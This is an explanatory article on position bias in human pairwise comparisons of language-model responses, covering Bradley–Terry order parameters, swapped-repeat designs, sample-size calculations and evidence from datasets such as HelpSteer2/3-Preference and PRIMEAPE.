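# Position and presentation-order bias in human pairwise comparisons of responses

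## What is being compared, and what counts as position bias?

Position bias is a systematic effect of an item's position on the chance that a person chooses it. It occurs in pairwise comparison, where a person looks at two items and says which is better. Psychologists have measured preferences this way since the 1920s, when L. L. Thurstone gave the method a statistical footing. In a taste test, a sample may win because the taster tries it first. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, a paper on the statistics of pairwise comparisons, uses the same mathematics for this order effect as for a sports team's home advantage, since both give one side a better chance of winning regardless of who or what occupies it.

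Developers of language models now use pairwise comparison on a large scale. They pay or invite people, called raters here (many papers say annotators or workers), to compare two answers to the same question, and they use the choices to train and rank models. When a rater's choice depends partly on which answer came first, the data reflect the order of the answers as well as their quality.

### One comparison from the rater's side

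*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical task. The rater reads a prompt (the user's request to the model) and two responses, labelled Response 1 and Response 2. The rater first scores each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and a few other qualities, then compares the two by choosing one of seven options. Three options favour Response 1 ("much better", "better", "slightly better"), three favour Response 2 in the same degrees, and the last is for pairs in which neither response is valid and both are so bad that naming a winner is pointless. The rater also writes a reason for the choice.

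Raters had no option for "equally good". The designers left it out to make raters choose a side and look harder at small differences. Ties still occurred when the team combined the answers. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, and the team averaged the three closest scores and rounded the result. Scores of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average to about −0.3, which rounds to zero. About 22% of the pairs were ties, and the team kept them out of training.

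Other screens do offer a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the public website of the same name, where visitors type their own prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. Visitors vote for one and learn the models' names only afterwards. If they cannot decide, they can continue the conversation or press "tie" or "both are bad". By January 2024, the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) calls designs without a tie option forced choice and designs with one non-forced choice. Graded scales can be either kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint.

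Allowing ties can change how much position bias raters show. When raters see no difference between two responses but must choose one, something other than quality decides the choice. They might choose at random, which favours neither side, or be influenced by position. A tie option removes some of these cases from the decided comparisons, so the same raters might show more position bias under one design than under the other.

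### What the choices are for

A preference dataset is a collection of such comparisons. Each one records the prompt, the two responses, the winner, and sometimes the strength of the preference or the rater's reason. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one of the larger public datasets, contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Teams mainly use preference data to rank models against each other, as Chatbot Arena does, and to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey with the same title as the textbook, explains that comparisons suit training because people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer from scratch.

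People cannot judge every new response a language model produces during training, so developers use preference data to train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses instead. The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, the score. Developers then train the first model to produce responses that score highly.

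To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a score *r* and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If one response has a score of 1.5 and another has 0.5, the difference is 1, so the first should win with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same probability, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the difference the same. Two responses with equal scores should each win half the time. The difference between the first response's score and the second's is the first's log-odds of winning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing.

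Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the responses that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The data label the responses in each pair "chosen" and "rejected", but neither the data nor the formula includes which one appeared first on the rater's screen. If position influenced some choices, that effect can appear in the fitted model only through the scores. Chiang and colleagues use the same formula to rank language models, with one score per model instead of one per response.

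### The definition, with an example

A pairwise comparison shows position bias when swapping the positions of the two responses, with nothing else changed, changes the chance that a given response wins. *PerSo* (2026), a study of social intelligence in language models, similarly describes it as a tendency to favour the first or second option regardless of its content.

Suppose two responses, X and Y, are equally good, so raters who ignored order would split evenly between them. A thousand raters see X first, and another thousand see Y first.

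| Order | Choose X | Choose Y | First-choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 550 | 450 | 55% |
| Y first | 450 | 550 | 55% |

The first-choice rate is the share of decided comparisons in which raters pick the response that appears first. Here it is 55% in both rows, and the winner changes with the order even though the responses themselves stay the same. Someone who collected only the top row would conclude that X is the better response. Across both rows, each response wins 1,000 times, which is why researchers often arrange for each response to appear equally often in each position (counterbalancing). In the Bradley–Terry model, a 55–45 split corresponds to a score difference of about 0.2. This difference is the advantage of appearing first in this example, and statisticians who include such a term in the model call it the order parameter, γ.

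The table does not show what produces the 55%. All the raters might slightly favor the first response. Or nine in ten might be unaffected by position while the tenth always picks the first response regardless of content (a position-only answer). That would also give 55%, with 45% from the nine and 10% from the tenth.

An uneven count in real data is weaker evidence of position bias than the table might suggest, because real responses are seldom equally good and their order is not always random. Wang and colleagues found that Response 2 won somewhat more often than Response 1 in HelpSteer2-Preference. They suggest that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses, or that raters may have been more impressed by the response they read last. Only the second explanation is position bias. *PerSo* contains a similar warning about its human data, because the correct answer came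 second in most of the cases its annotators saw.

### Place, reading order and label

On a typical screen, "position" combines location, reading order and label. An English-speaking rater probably reads the response on the left first, and that response is also labelled "A" or "Response 1". If raters favour it, any of these could be the reason.

Reading habits link "left" with "first". According to the review *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*, people who read from left to right also tend to scan pictures from left to right, while readers of Hebrew or Arabic tend to scan them from right to left. The habit extends to abstract shapes with no direction of their own, and it is weaker among readers of Japanese, which is written in more than one direction. In *Learning Where to Look for High Value Improves Decision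 Making Asymmetrically*, people choosing between two foods on a screen looked left first more often than chance would predict, even when the better food was equally likely to be on either side.

Reading direction may not be the whole explanation. *Behavioural asymmetries on the greyscales task* discusses an earlier experiment by Nicholls and Roberts in which people judged which of two shaded bars was darker. Right-to-left readers also leaned left, and Nicholls and Roberts concluded that scanning habits were not the cause. But their right-to-left group consisted of 20 Hebrew readers, who also encounter left-to-right notation in arithmetic and music, so the question remains open. Preference data will not easily settle it. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference covers 13 languages, from Chinese to Polish, all normally read from left to right on a screen. Data from Arabic-speaking raters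 who read the right-hand response first, on a screen that puts "Response 1" on the left, would be far more informative.

The order in which people view options can also matter, separately from where the options appear. In *Attention as foraging for information and value*, an eye-tracking study, people chose between two gambles. Which gamble they looked at first was essentially random with respect to the stakes and probabilities, yet they tended to choose it. They also tended to choose the gamble they looked at last, but this is harder to interpret because people may simply look at what they are about to choose. Another eye-tracking study, *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias*, groups its data by whether a person looked at an item first or second, not by side. When people chose between snacks, their initial look at the second item lasted longer than their initial look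 at the first.

Two long responses take longer to read than gambles or snacks take to look at. A rater may read the left response to the end, or skim both openings and jump back and forth. Researchers can't tell which from the layout alone, so some have begun to record how raters read. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a set-up that shows two responses in side-by-side boxes and logs gaze and mouse positions about every tenth of a second. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) uses only the mouse, because webcams are usually too imprecise to capture eye movements in reading and laboratory eye trackers are impractical for raters who work online.

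The label is the easiest of these to overlook. In *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions*, people compared two descriptions of a patient's health, with state A always on the left and state B on the right. Most looked slightly longer at the left one, though three looked longer at the right. We cannot tell from this layout whether the letter A contributed anything. An experimenter would have to put "B" on the left in half of the comparisons to find out.

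Other layouts separate some of these factors. When one response is above the other, left and right no longer differ, and the upper response comes first whether raters read from left to right or right to left. However, a long upper response can push the lower one off the screen, and a rater in a hurry may never scroll to the end of the lower one. *Seeing through the forest* cites a study in which shoppers short of time looked at more items when the products were in a row than when they were in a column. This suggests that layout could also matter when raters compare responses, but shop displays are so different from two blocks of text that the study provides little evidence about the size or direction of any effect.

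When responses are shown one at a time, they differ in order but not in screen position. Unless raters can go back, they must compare the second response with their memory of the first. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), online workers placed circles one by one on a ten-step scale and could not go back to change an answer, a design chosen to resemble competitions whose judges must rely on memory. The later response is fresher in memory, so a bias toward the second response in this format would not contradict a bias toward the left response on a side-by-side screen.

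### Noise and carry-over

Raters also contradict themselves when the layout stays the same. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same response more than once. One had scored a stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. These were ratings of single responses. The pairwise equivalent would be a rater picking X on Monday and Y on Tuesday, with X on the left both times.

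Random wavering in raters' choices pulls the split between a good and a bad response toward 50–50 without favouring the left or the right, whereas position bias favours one side. More comparisons make the two easier to distinguish, because random variation averages out and a real bias does not. A fair coin lands heads at least 55 times in 100 tosses about 18% of the time, so a 55–45 split between left and right in 100 comparisons could easily be luck. It lands heads at least 550 times in 1,000 tosses less than once in a thousand attempts, so chance would rarely produce the same split in 1,000 comparisons.

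Not all inconsistency is random, however. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters scored content as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100 on average. That lean concerns the content rather than its position, so a rater can be unreliable, even in a consistent direction, without having any position bias.

Researchers also use the phrase "order effect" for carry-over, where earlier tasks influence the judgment in a later one. Position bias is different because it comes from the arrangement within a single task. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an example of carry-over. One annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next text seemed more objective and got a lower subjectivity score than it might otherwise have had. The paper cites similar effects in ratings of product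 reviews and offensive language. Each of the Estonian annotators received the texts in a different random order, which keeps any one sequence from affecting everyone's scores in the same way. Shuffling the order of pairwise comparisons would not correct the position bias that arises when a response always appears on the left.

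## How can position bias be told apart from a real difference in quality?

The easiest way to measure position bias is to count how often raters pick the first response, but raters also pick it when it is better. Differences in quality cancel out in this count only if the better response comes first about as often as it comes second.

Suppose a strong system beats a weak one in 70% of comparisons, and raters ignore position. The strong system's response appears second in 800 of 1,000 comparisons. Raters choose the first response in 140 of the 200 comparisons where the strong system wrote it, and in 240 of the 800 where the weak system did. They therefore choose the first response 38% of the time, which looks like a heavy bias toward the second response even though position had no effect on their choices. The surplus of wins for Response 2 in HelpSteer2-Preference could have arisen this way.

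Showing one system first more often than the other can also make a real bias appear reversed. Suppose raters favour the first response, so the strong system wins 75% of the time when it is shown first and 65% when it is shown second. The table shows how often each group of raters chooses the first response.

| Raters | Strong system second in 800 of 1,000 | Strong system second in 500 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
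| Ignore position | 38% | 50% |
| Favour the first response | 43% | 55% |

In the lopsided data, raters who favour the first response appear to favour the second. Only the balanced column is correct for both groups.

Random order produces this balance on average, but the shuffle must happen before the rater sees the pair. Researchers often shuffle responses again later, for example before passing old comparisons to an AI judge. After that, the data will show humans choosing the first response close to 50% of the time, however biased they were. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), humans preferred the second response almost exactly half the time in data with randomized positions. This is evidence of little position bias only if the raters saw the responses in that randomized order.

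### How many comparisons does it take?

A first-choice rate of 52% in balanced data could come from a small bias or from luck. The standard formula for the number of comparisons needed to tell them apart appears in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook. With *p*₀ for the rate without bias and *p*₁ for the rate we want to be able to detect, it is

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

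The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive in one study out of twenty when there is no bias. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the study would detect a true rate of *p*₁ four times out of five. For 50% against 52%, the numerator is about 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Dividing by 0.02 gives 70, which squared is about 4,900 comparisons. A small correction for working with whole numbers adds another 50. In a study of that size, unbiased raters would produce a rate between 48.6% and 51.4% about 95% of the time.

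Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. Detecting that raters choose one position 51% of the time instead of 50% takes about 19,600 comparisons, while detecting 55% takes about 780. Many human evaluations are far too small to detect a two-point bias, so a bias of that size may be present even when they find no significant effect.

The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they aren't when the same people judge many pairs. If ten raters judge 490 pairs each and one of them always picks the first response, that rater alone raises the overall rate of first-response choices from 50% to 55%. A calculation that ignores who made each choice would show a highly significant bias among raters, even though a single rater caused it.

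### Showing the same pair twice

Another approach is to remove the quality difference. In *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise*, listeners chose among three intervals that all contained the same sound. They chose the first interval 37.7% of the time, the second 33.8% and the third 28.6%, and 15 of the 17 listeners favoured a particular interval. The sounds could not have caused these preferences. Bias is also not limited to identical stimuli. In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) reanalysed 17 experiments in which people chose between two successive presentations, and found little support for the common claim that this procedure is unbiased.

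Two identical paragraphs would give the trick away, so researchers who work with text use swapped repeats instead. The rater compares X and Y with X first and later sees the same pair with Y first. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, an evaluation of models in ten Indian languages, did this for 10% of their pairs. If there is no tie option, four things can happen:

| Choice when X is first | Choice when Y is first | Outcome |
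|---|---|---|
| X | X | Consistent: X wins twice |
| Y | Y | Consistent: Y wins twice |
| X | Y | Reversal: first position both times |
| Y | X | Reversal: second position both times |

When a rater picks the same response in both orders, they choose the first position once and the second position once, so consistent repeats cannot push the first-choice rate above or below 50%. Only reversals, where the rater's preferred response changes with the order, show the direction of the bias.

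The same rater should judge the pair in both orders. If a different rater judges the swapped pair, the winner may change because the two people disagree. Allowing ties adds other possible outcomes, such as a tie in one order and a win for the response shown first in the other. In *Judging the Judges*, a study of AI judges, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) count that combination as a lean toward the first position, which seems reasonable for people too.

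### A shift in every choice, or a share of empty ones

To get from reversals to the size of a bias, we need some idea of how position enters a choice. One account adds a constant to the log-odds of choosing the first response:

$$P(\text{first chosen}) = \sigma(d + \gamma), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *d* is the first response's score minus the second's, and γ is the order parameter. When γ = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) credits the extension to Davidson and Beaver (1977) and applies it to the advantage of playing white in chess. In *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, Mattos and Ramos (2021) give a preference for items on the left as one example of such an order effect. Statisticians can use the same equation to estimate γ from comparisons of many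 systems at once.

The other account leaves most choices untouched. A share λ of answers are position-only, and each of these goes to the first response with probability *q*. The remaining answers depend on content alone, so in balanced data they split evenly between first and second. The first-choice rate is then

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \lambda q \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \lambda\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

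We cannot infer from the first-choice rate how many raters have stopped reading. The rate is 55% when one rater in ten always picks the first response, as in the earlier example, but also when 20% of answers are position-only and three-quarters of those go to the first response. If position-only answers split evenly, the rate is 50% even when λ is large.

Win counts can't distinguish position bias from a real judgment of quality. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes that an AI system that always chooses the first of two texts gives each side exactly half the wins in balanced data. Its win counts would look the same as those of a careful judge who finds the two sides equally good.

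A shift mainly affects close pairs, where a small push can decide the outcome, and hardly matters when one response is plainly better. Position-only answers affect easy and hard pairs equally. In the table below, each bias produces a 55% first-choice rate on even pairs (γ = 0.2 for the shift, and λ = 0.1 with *q* = 1 for position-only answers).

| Score gap | Better response wins, no bias | It wins when second, shift | It wins when second, position-only | First-choice rate, shift | First-choice rate, position-only |
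|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 88% | 86% | 79% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 88% | 50% | 55% |

Pairs in which one response is obviously better therefore distinguish the accounts. If raters still choose a nonsensical first response over a good second one in a tenth of such pairs, a shift of 0.2 cannot be the reason. The table also shows that, under the shift account, the first-choice rate depends on how close the pairs are in quality. Two groups of raters with the same γ can therefore have rates of 55% and 52% because one group received harder comparisons.

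A biased person might have a shifted threshold for choosing one answer, or might give that answer on a share of trials whatever they see. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner, 2019) provides some evidence on which account is right, though not from people reading text. Participants saw a striped patch for a tenth of a second and pressed a key to report whether it pointed up or down relative to an imagined mark on the right. In other trials they imagined the mark on the left, which swapped the keys for the two directions of tilt. Like repeating a comparison with the responses in swapped positions, this separates what a person sees from a preference for one answer. Of the 32 participants, 15 had a bias in the decision itself. Adding to the model a share of responses that went to one key whatever the tilt did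 not significantly improve the fit for anyone. A shift in the threshold for choosing "up" or "down" described the data better.

I don't expect that result to carry over fully to paid raters. A rater can save minutes by not reading two long responses, while a laboratory participant gains little by not glancing at a pattern.

A third possibility is that raters judge by content when they can and guess, favoring one position, when they are undecided. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) found that this model and the shifted threshold fitted forced-choice data equally well, although Linares and colleagues found that the shift fitted better for nearly all the cases of decision bias in their own data. Biased guessing also concentrates on close pairs, so a bias that disappears on easy pairs is evidence against position-only answers but does not establish a shift. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana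 (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, recommend giving people a third key for "undecided". If raters use it, any lean that remains in the decided comparisons probably has a cause other than guessing.

### Estimating γ from the reversals

Under the shift account, reversals reveal γ without anyone having to know how good the responses are. Let *d* be X's score minus Y's. X wins from the first position with probability σ(*d* + γ), and Y wins from the first position with probability σ(−*d* + γ). If the rater's two choices are independent, the probability of choosing the first position both times is the product of these. The probability of choosing the second position both times is the product of their complements. Because σ(*x*)/(1 − σ(*x*)) = *e*ˣ, the ratio simplifies:

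$$\frac{P(\text{first both times})}{P(\text{second both times})} = \frac{\sigma(d+\gamma)}{1-\sigma(d+\gamma)}\cdot\frac{\sigma(-d+\gamma)}{1-\sigma(-d+\gamma)} = e^{d+\gamma}\,e^{-d+\gamma} = e^{2\gamma}$$

The quality difference cancels out of the ratio. Close pairs produce more reversals than lopsided pairs, but the expected ratio is the same for both, so researchers can add up the reversals from all pairs.

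For example, raters might judge 200 pairs twice, with the order swapped the second time. They pick the same response both times in 140 pairs, the first position both times in 36, and the second position both times in 24. The ratio is 36/24 = 1.5, so the position effect γ is half the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.20. With that effect, raters would choose the first of two equally good responses about 55% of the time. Across all 400 judgments, they chose the first response 212 times, or 53%, which is lower because many of the pairs were not close in quality.

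An exact sign test can check whether the 36–24 split is more than luck. Without position bias, each reversal is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test's *p*-value is the probability that 60 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 36–24, which is about 0.16. This is also the exact form of McNemar's test, which, as *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* explains, uses only the pairs whose two results disagree. The exact test is somewhat too cautious, and Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a variant called mid-*p*, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. Here it gives about 0.12, still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

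That does not mean the raters are unbiased. An approximate 95% interval for the split on an even pair runs from 49–51 to 61–39, which includes both no bias and a large one. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, part of the documentation for the AI-judge testing package pairwiseLLM, also cautions that a large *p*-value is not evidence that bias is absent. By the NIST formula, detecting a 60–40 split among reversals with 80% power takes about 194 reversals. If three repeats in ten produce a reversal, as in the example, this requires about 650 swapped repeats.

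It would be a mistake to treat the 400 choices as 400 separate observations in order to reach significance sooner. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge compare research proposals in both orders. They treated each pair as one observation because counting each order separately would have doubled the apparent sample size.

The derivation also depends on assumptions that can fail. Raters may remember a pair and repeat their earlier verdict. If they do so equally often whichever position they chose before, both kinds of reversal shrink in proportion and the ratio stays the same, but there are fewer reversals to estimate it from. Variation in γ between pairs is a bigger problem. Glickman suspected that stronger chess players make better use of the white pieces, but data from 11,802 decisive games did not settle the question. For raters, γ might be larger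 with long responses than with short ones, and the ratio from a mixed set would then be a kind of average, weighted toward the pairs that produce the most reversals.

Position-only answers do not follow the rule. With λ = 0.1 and *q* = 1, the ratio is about 1.5 for even pairs but about 8 for pairs with a score gap of 4, because careful raters almost never reverse when the gap is that large. Comparing the ratio in close and lopsided pairs is therefore another way to tell the accounts apart, if the lopsided pairs produce enough reversals.

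### Why the total number of reversals misleads

Raters with no position bias still sometimes change their choice when the order of two responses is swapped. If the responses are equally good and a rater effectively chooses at random, the winner changes half the time. With a score gap of 2 it changes in 21% of repeats, and with a gap of 4 in about 3.5%. The overall share of swapped repeats in which the winner changes therefore mostly measures how close the pairs were and how much the raters waver.

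Position bias barely changes the total share of reversals. On an even pair, a γ of 0.2 raises the expected share from 50% to only 50.5%, while the ratio of choosing whichever response came first both times to choosing whichever came second both times moves from 1:1 to about 3:2. Repeating some pairs in the same order would show how often raters change their minds without a swap, but subtracting that rate still doesn't make the total a good measure of position bias. The expected difference between swapped and same-order repeats is the square of the change in a response's chance of winning when it moves from first to second. If that chance falls from 55% to 45%, the difference is 0.10², or one percentage point, which would take an enormous sample to detect.

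How often a judge keeps the same winner when the order is swapped doesn't show which position its reversals favour. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had AI models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, with every pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini kept the same winner at similar rates in the two tasks, 80% for readability and 73% for essays, but 97% of its reversals favoured the first text in the readability task and only 3% did in the essay task. Reversals were also much more common among close pairs. In the readability task, the model kept the same winner in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most widely separated quarter.

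### Opposite biases cancel

The direction of reversals can mislead when pooled across raters, because opposite biases can cancel out. Suppose ten raters judge pairs of equally good responses. Five choose the first response 60% of the time, and the other five choose the second 60% of the time. As a group, they choose the first response 50% of the time and the two kinds of reversal are equally common, so the sign test detects no bias even though position influences all ten raters.

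Some participants in the tilt experiment leaned toward one answer and some toward the other, and the listeners who heard identical sounds also varied considerably. Individuals can therefore have strong habits even when the average bias is close to zero. These habits largely cancel in a ranking built from thousands of raters who see the responses in random order, but not in a specialised part of a dataset where two or three people made all the choices.

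To find them, researchers have to count each rater's reversals separately. A rater from the first half of the imaginary group who judged 100 evenly matched pairs in both orders would choose the first position both times for about 36 pairs and the second position both times for about 16, a difference large enough to detect (*p* ≈ 0.01). But few raters do that many repeats, and testing many raters produces false alarms. A test at the 5% level would flag about two of 40 unbiased raters.

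## How large is the bias when people compare answers from language models?

In published counts, people favoured one position by about 3 to 14 percentage points over an even split, but the favoured position varied. In most of these counts, the better response may have appeared more often in the favoured position. A small 2023 experiment avoided this problem by showing each pair in both orders, but it reports only half of the result.

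### Two large datasets with different leans

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Response 2 won 41.6% of 9,125 tasks, Response 1 won 36.5%, and the rest were ties. Response 1 won 46.7% of the roughly 7,100 tasks that were not ties. If both positions were equally likely to win, that figure would fall between 48.8% and 51.2% in about 95% of samples of that size, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

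Each of these verdicts combines several raters' scores, and the way Wang and colleagues combined them can make a lean look larger. They discarded a task if the three scores they averaged were more than two points apart. Raters could not give a score of zero, so three scores that close together either all favour the same response or average to a number that rounds to a tie. A response therefore wins only when all three raters favour it. If each rater picks Response 1 in 48% of evenly matched pairs, all three pick it in 11.1% of pairs and all three pick Response 2 in 14.1%, so Response 1 wins only 44% of the decided pairs. The lean among individual raters in HelpSteer2-Preference may therefore have been smaller than the lean in the combined verdicts (46.7%).

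Most of Response 2's surplus came from weak preferences. Response 2 was rated "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 points between them. A small position bias would have this effect, because it would mainly decide close pairs. But the same pattern would appear if the second response often came from a slightly better model.

The helpfulness ratings do little to decide between these explanations. Response 2 had the higher rating in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, a gap almost the same size as the one in the preferences. We would expect this if stronger models had supplied more of the second responses. However, raters gave these scores with both responses in front of them, just before comparing the two in the same task. If reading a response last made it seem more impressive, that could have raised both its rating and the preference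 for it. Raters may also have tried to be consistent with the scores they had just given. The difference in ratings and the strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90, so the ratings are hardly independent evidence. A count of how often each model supplied Response 1 and Response 2 would be more useful.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues give the mean preference on the same scale. Negative numbers indicate a preference for Response 1 and positive numbers a preference for Response 2. The table also gives the standard error, which is roughly how far a mean would typically differ from its true value by chance.

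| Part of the dataset | Comparisons | Mean preference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 0.020 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| All | 40,476 | −0.003 | 0.010 |

The overall mean is close to zero because opposite biases cancel. People favor Response 1 on code by about six standard errors, but slightly favor Response 2 in the other three categories.

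The mean of −0.128 depends on the strength of preferences as well as their direction, so it can't be converted directly into a win rate. Scores for code cluster near −2 and 2. If a typical win is worth a little under two score points, Response 1 would have won about 53% or 54% of the code comparisons, six to eight percentage points more than Response 2. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where slight preferences were more common, a mean of only 0.065 corresponded to a gap of 5.1 percentage points.

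Wang and colleagues say that uneven placement of the models or rater bias could explain these small leans. A habit shared by all raters, such as favouring whatever they read last, can't explain leans in both directions. Code raters might behave differently, because they had to have worked in software engineering and they read the longest responses in the dataset, averaging 2,101 characters against 1,157 in the multilingual part. Uneven placement could explain the difference just as easily. Seventeen models wrote the responses, including Codestral, which specialises in code. If a strong coding model appeared more often as Response 1, it would shift the code mean without affecting the others much.

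The average effect of position in these datasets was probably no more than a few points in either direction. Neither dataset rules out a large bias, because differences in quality could have hidden it. But those differences would have had to nearly cancel the bias in HelpSteer2-Preference and in all four parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, which would be quite a coincidence.

### Leans that may come from quality

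*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) provides a better check on position bias than HelpSteer2-Preference. Thirty-three annotators from a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of responses from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Two people judged each pair. Annotators preferred response A in 43% of cases and response B in 37%, and had no preference in 20%. When they had a preference, they chose A about 54% of the time.

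The same annotators also rated every response from 1 to 5, at a different time and in a reshuffled order. Each response appeared alone, so the task had no first or second position. The responses that had been in position A in the pairs still did better, with 23% receiving the top score, compared with 16% of the B responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the surplus for A reflects a difference in quality, not position bias.

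Quality probably did contribute, but the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of position. To test for one, we would need to know whether A won more often than the separate ratings predict. An annotator who had already compared a pair might also remember the verdict when rating the responses later. Even so, separate ratings are much more informative when raters don't see the two responses together. If Wang and colleagues had collected the HelpSteer2 ratings this way, the surplus for Response 2 would be easier to interpret.

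*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba, shows a larger lean. Fifteen annotators judged 2,205 pairs on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with a tie option for each. Excluding ties, they preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety, where the direction varied by language. Ties made up 13.8% of the overall-quality judgments, which leaves about 1,900 decided pairs on that criterion, too many for chance to plausibly explain the lean.

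The annotators seem to have worked carefully. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, checked facts where necessary and wrote a reason for each of the five judgments. The annotation lead or another annotator then reviewed the work. Position alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why they chose A 58% to 64% of the time.

Another possible explanation is how the pairs were built. Five models answered each question, giving ten pairs. If a program paired the models in the order of a fixed list, the first model would be response A in all four of its pairs, and the last model would be response B in all four. If strong models were near the top of the list, A would win more often even if raters ignored position. Mikhailov and colleagues don't mention random assignment to A and B when they describe the pairs, so something like this could have happened. The five criteria would not be separate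 evidence against it, since the two responses stayed in the same positions for all of them.

Mikhailov and colleagues reversed the order of the pairs for the twelve AI judges they tested, but not for the human judges. Reversing even a few hundred of the human comparisons would have shown how much of the surplus for A was due to position.

### The same pairs in both orders

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested people for order bias in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They recruited 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into 25 groups of three. Each group was assigned one question. Every worker in the group compared 15 pairs of model answers to it, then compared the same pairs again with the two answers in each pair swapped. This gave 375 different pairs and 1,125 swapped repeats across all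 workers.

The screen also partly controlled reading order. The answers were hidden at first, and the instructions told workers to double-click one button to see System A's answer, then another to see System B's. Workers then chose the answer that better fitted the question and a reference answer, with no option for a tie. They had to pass a short qualification round, and each earned $2.50 for the task.

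Koo and colleagues counted reversals toward the first answer separately from reversals toward the last. For people, they report only the higher of the two rates, 20% of pairs, and do not say which direction it was for. Vicuna, an open-weight model, scored 32% on the same measure.

The 20% figure alone is not proof of position bias, because workers choosing at random would score about 25% in each direction. The figure for the other direction is missing.

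Still, the 20% does set limits if it is an average across all workers. When every pair appears in both orders, the first-choice rate is one half plus half the difference between the two kinds of reversal:

$$\text{first-choice rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[P(\text{first both times}) - P(\text{last both times})\big]$$

The missing figure must lie between 0% and 20%. If it were 20%, the workers would have had no overall lean, and if it were 0%, they would have chosen the favoured position 60% of the time. The limits on γ, the order parameter, are much looser because γ depends on the ratio of the two figures. If the missing figure were 10%, the ratio would be 2 and workers would choose the favoured position in about 59% of evenly matched pairs. If it were 19%, they would do so in fewer than 51%.

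The workers' judgments would be unreliable at either end of this range. If the missing figure is close to 20%, the winner changed in about 40% of repeats, not far below the 50% expected from random choices, and the workers' choices were very noisy. If it is close to zero, their choices were steadier but position had a large effect. The answers came from a wide range of 2023 models, so many of the pairs were probably not close in quality, which makes frequent reversals harder to explain as near-ties.

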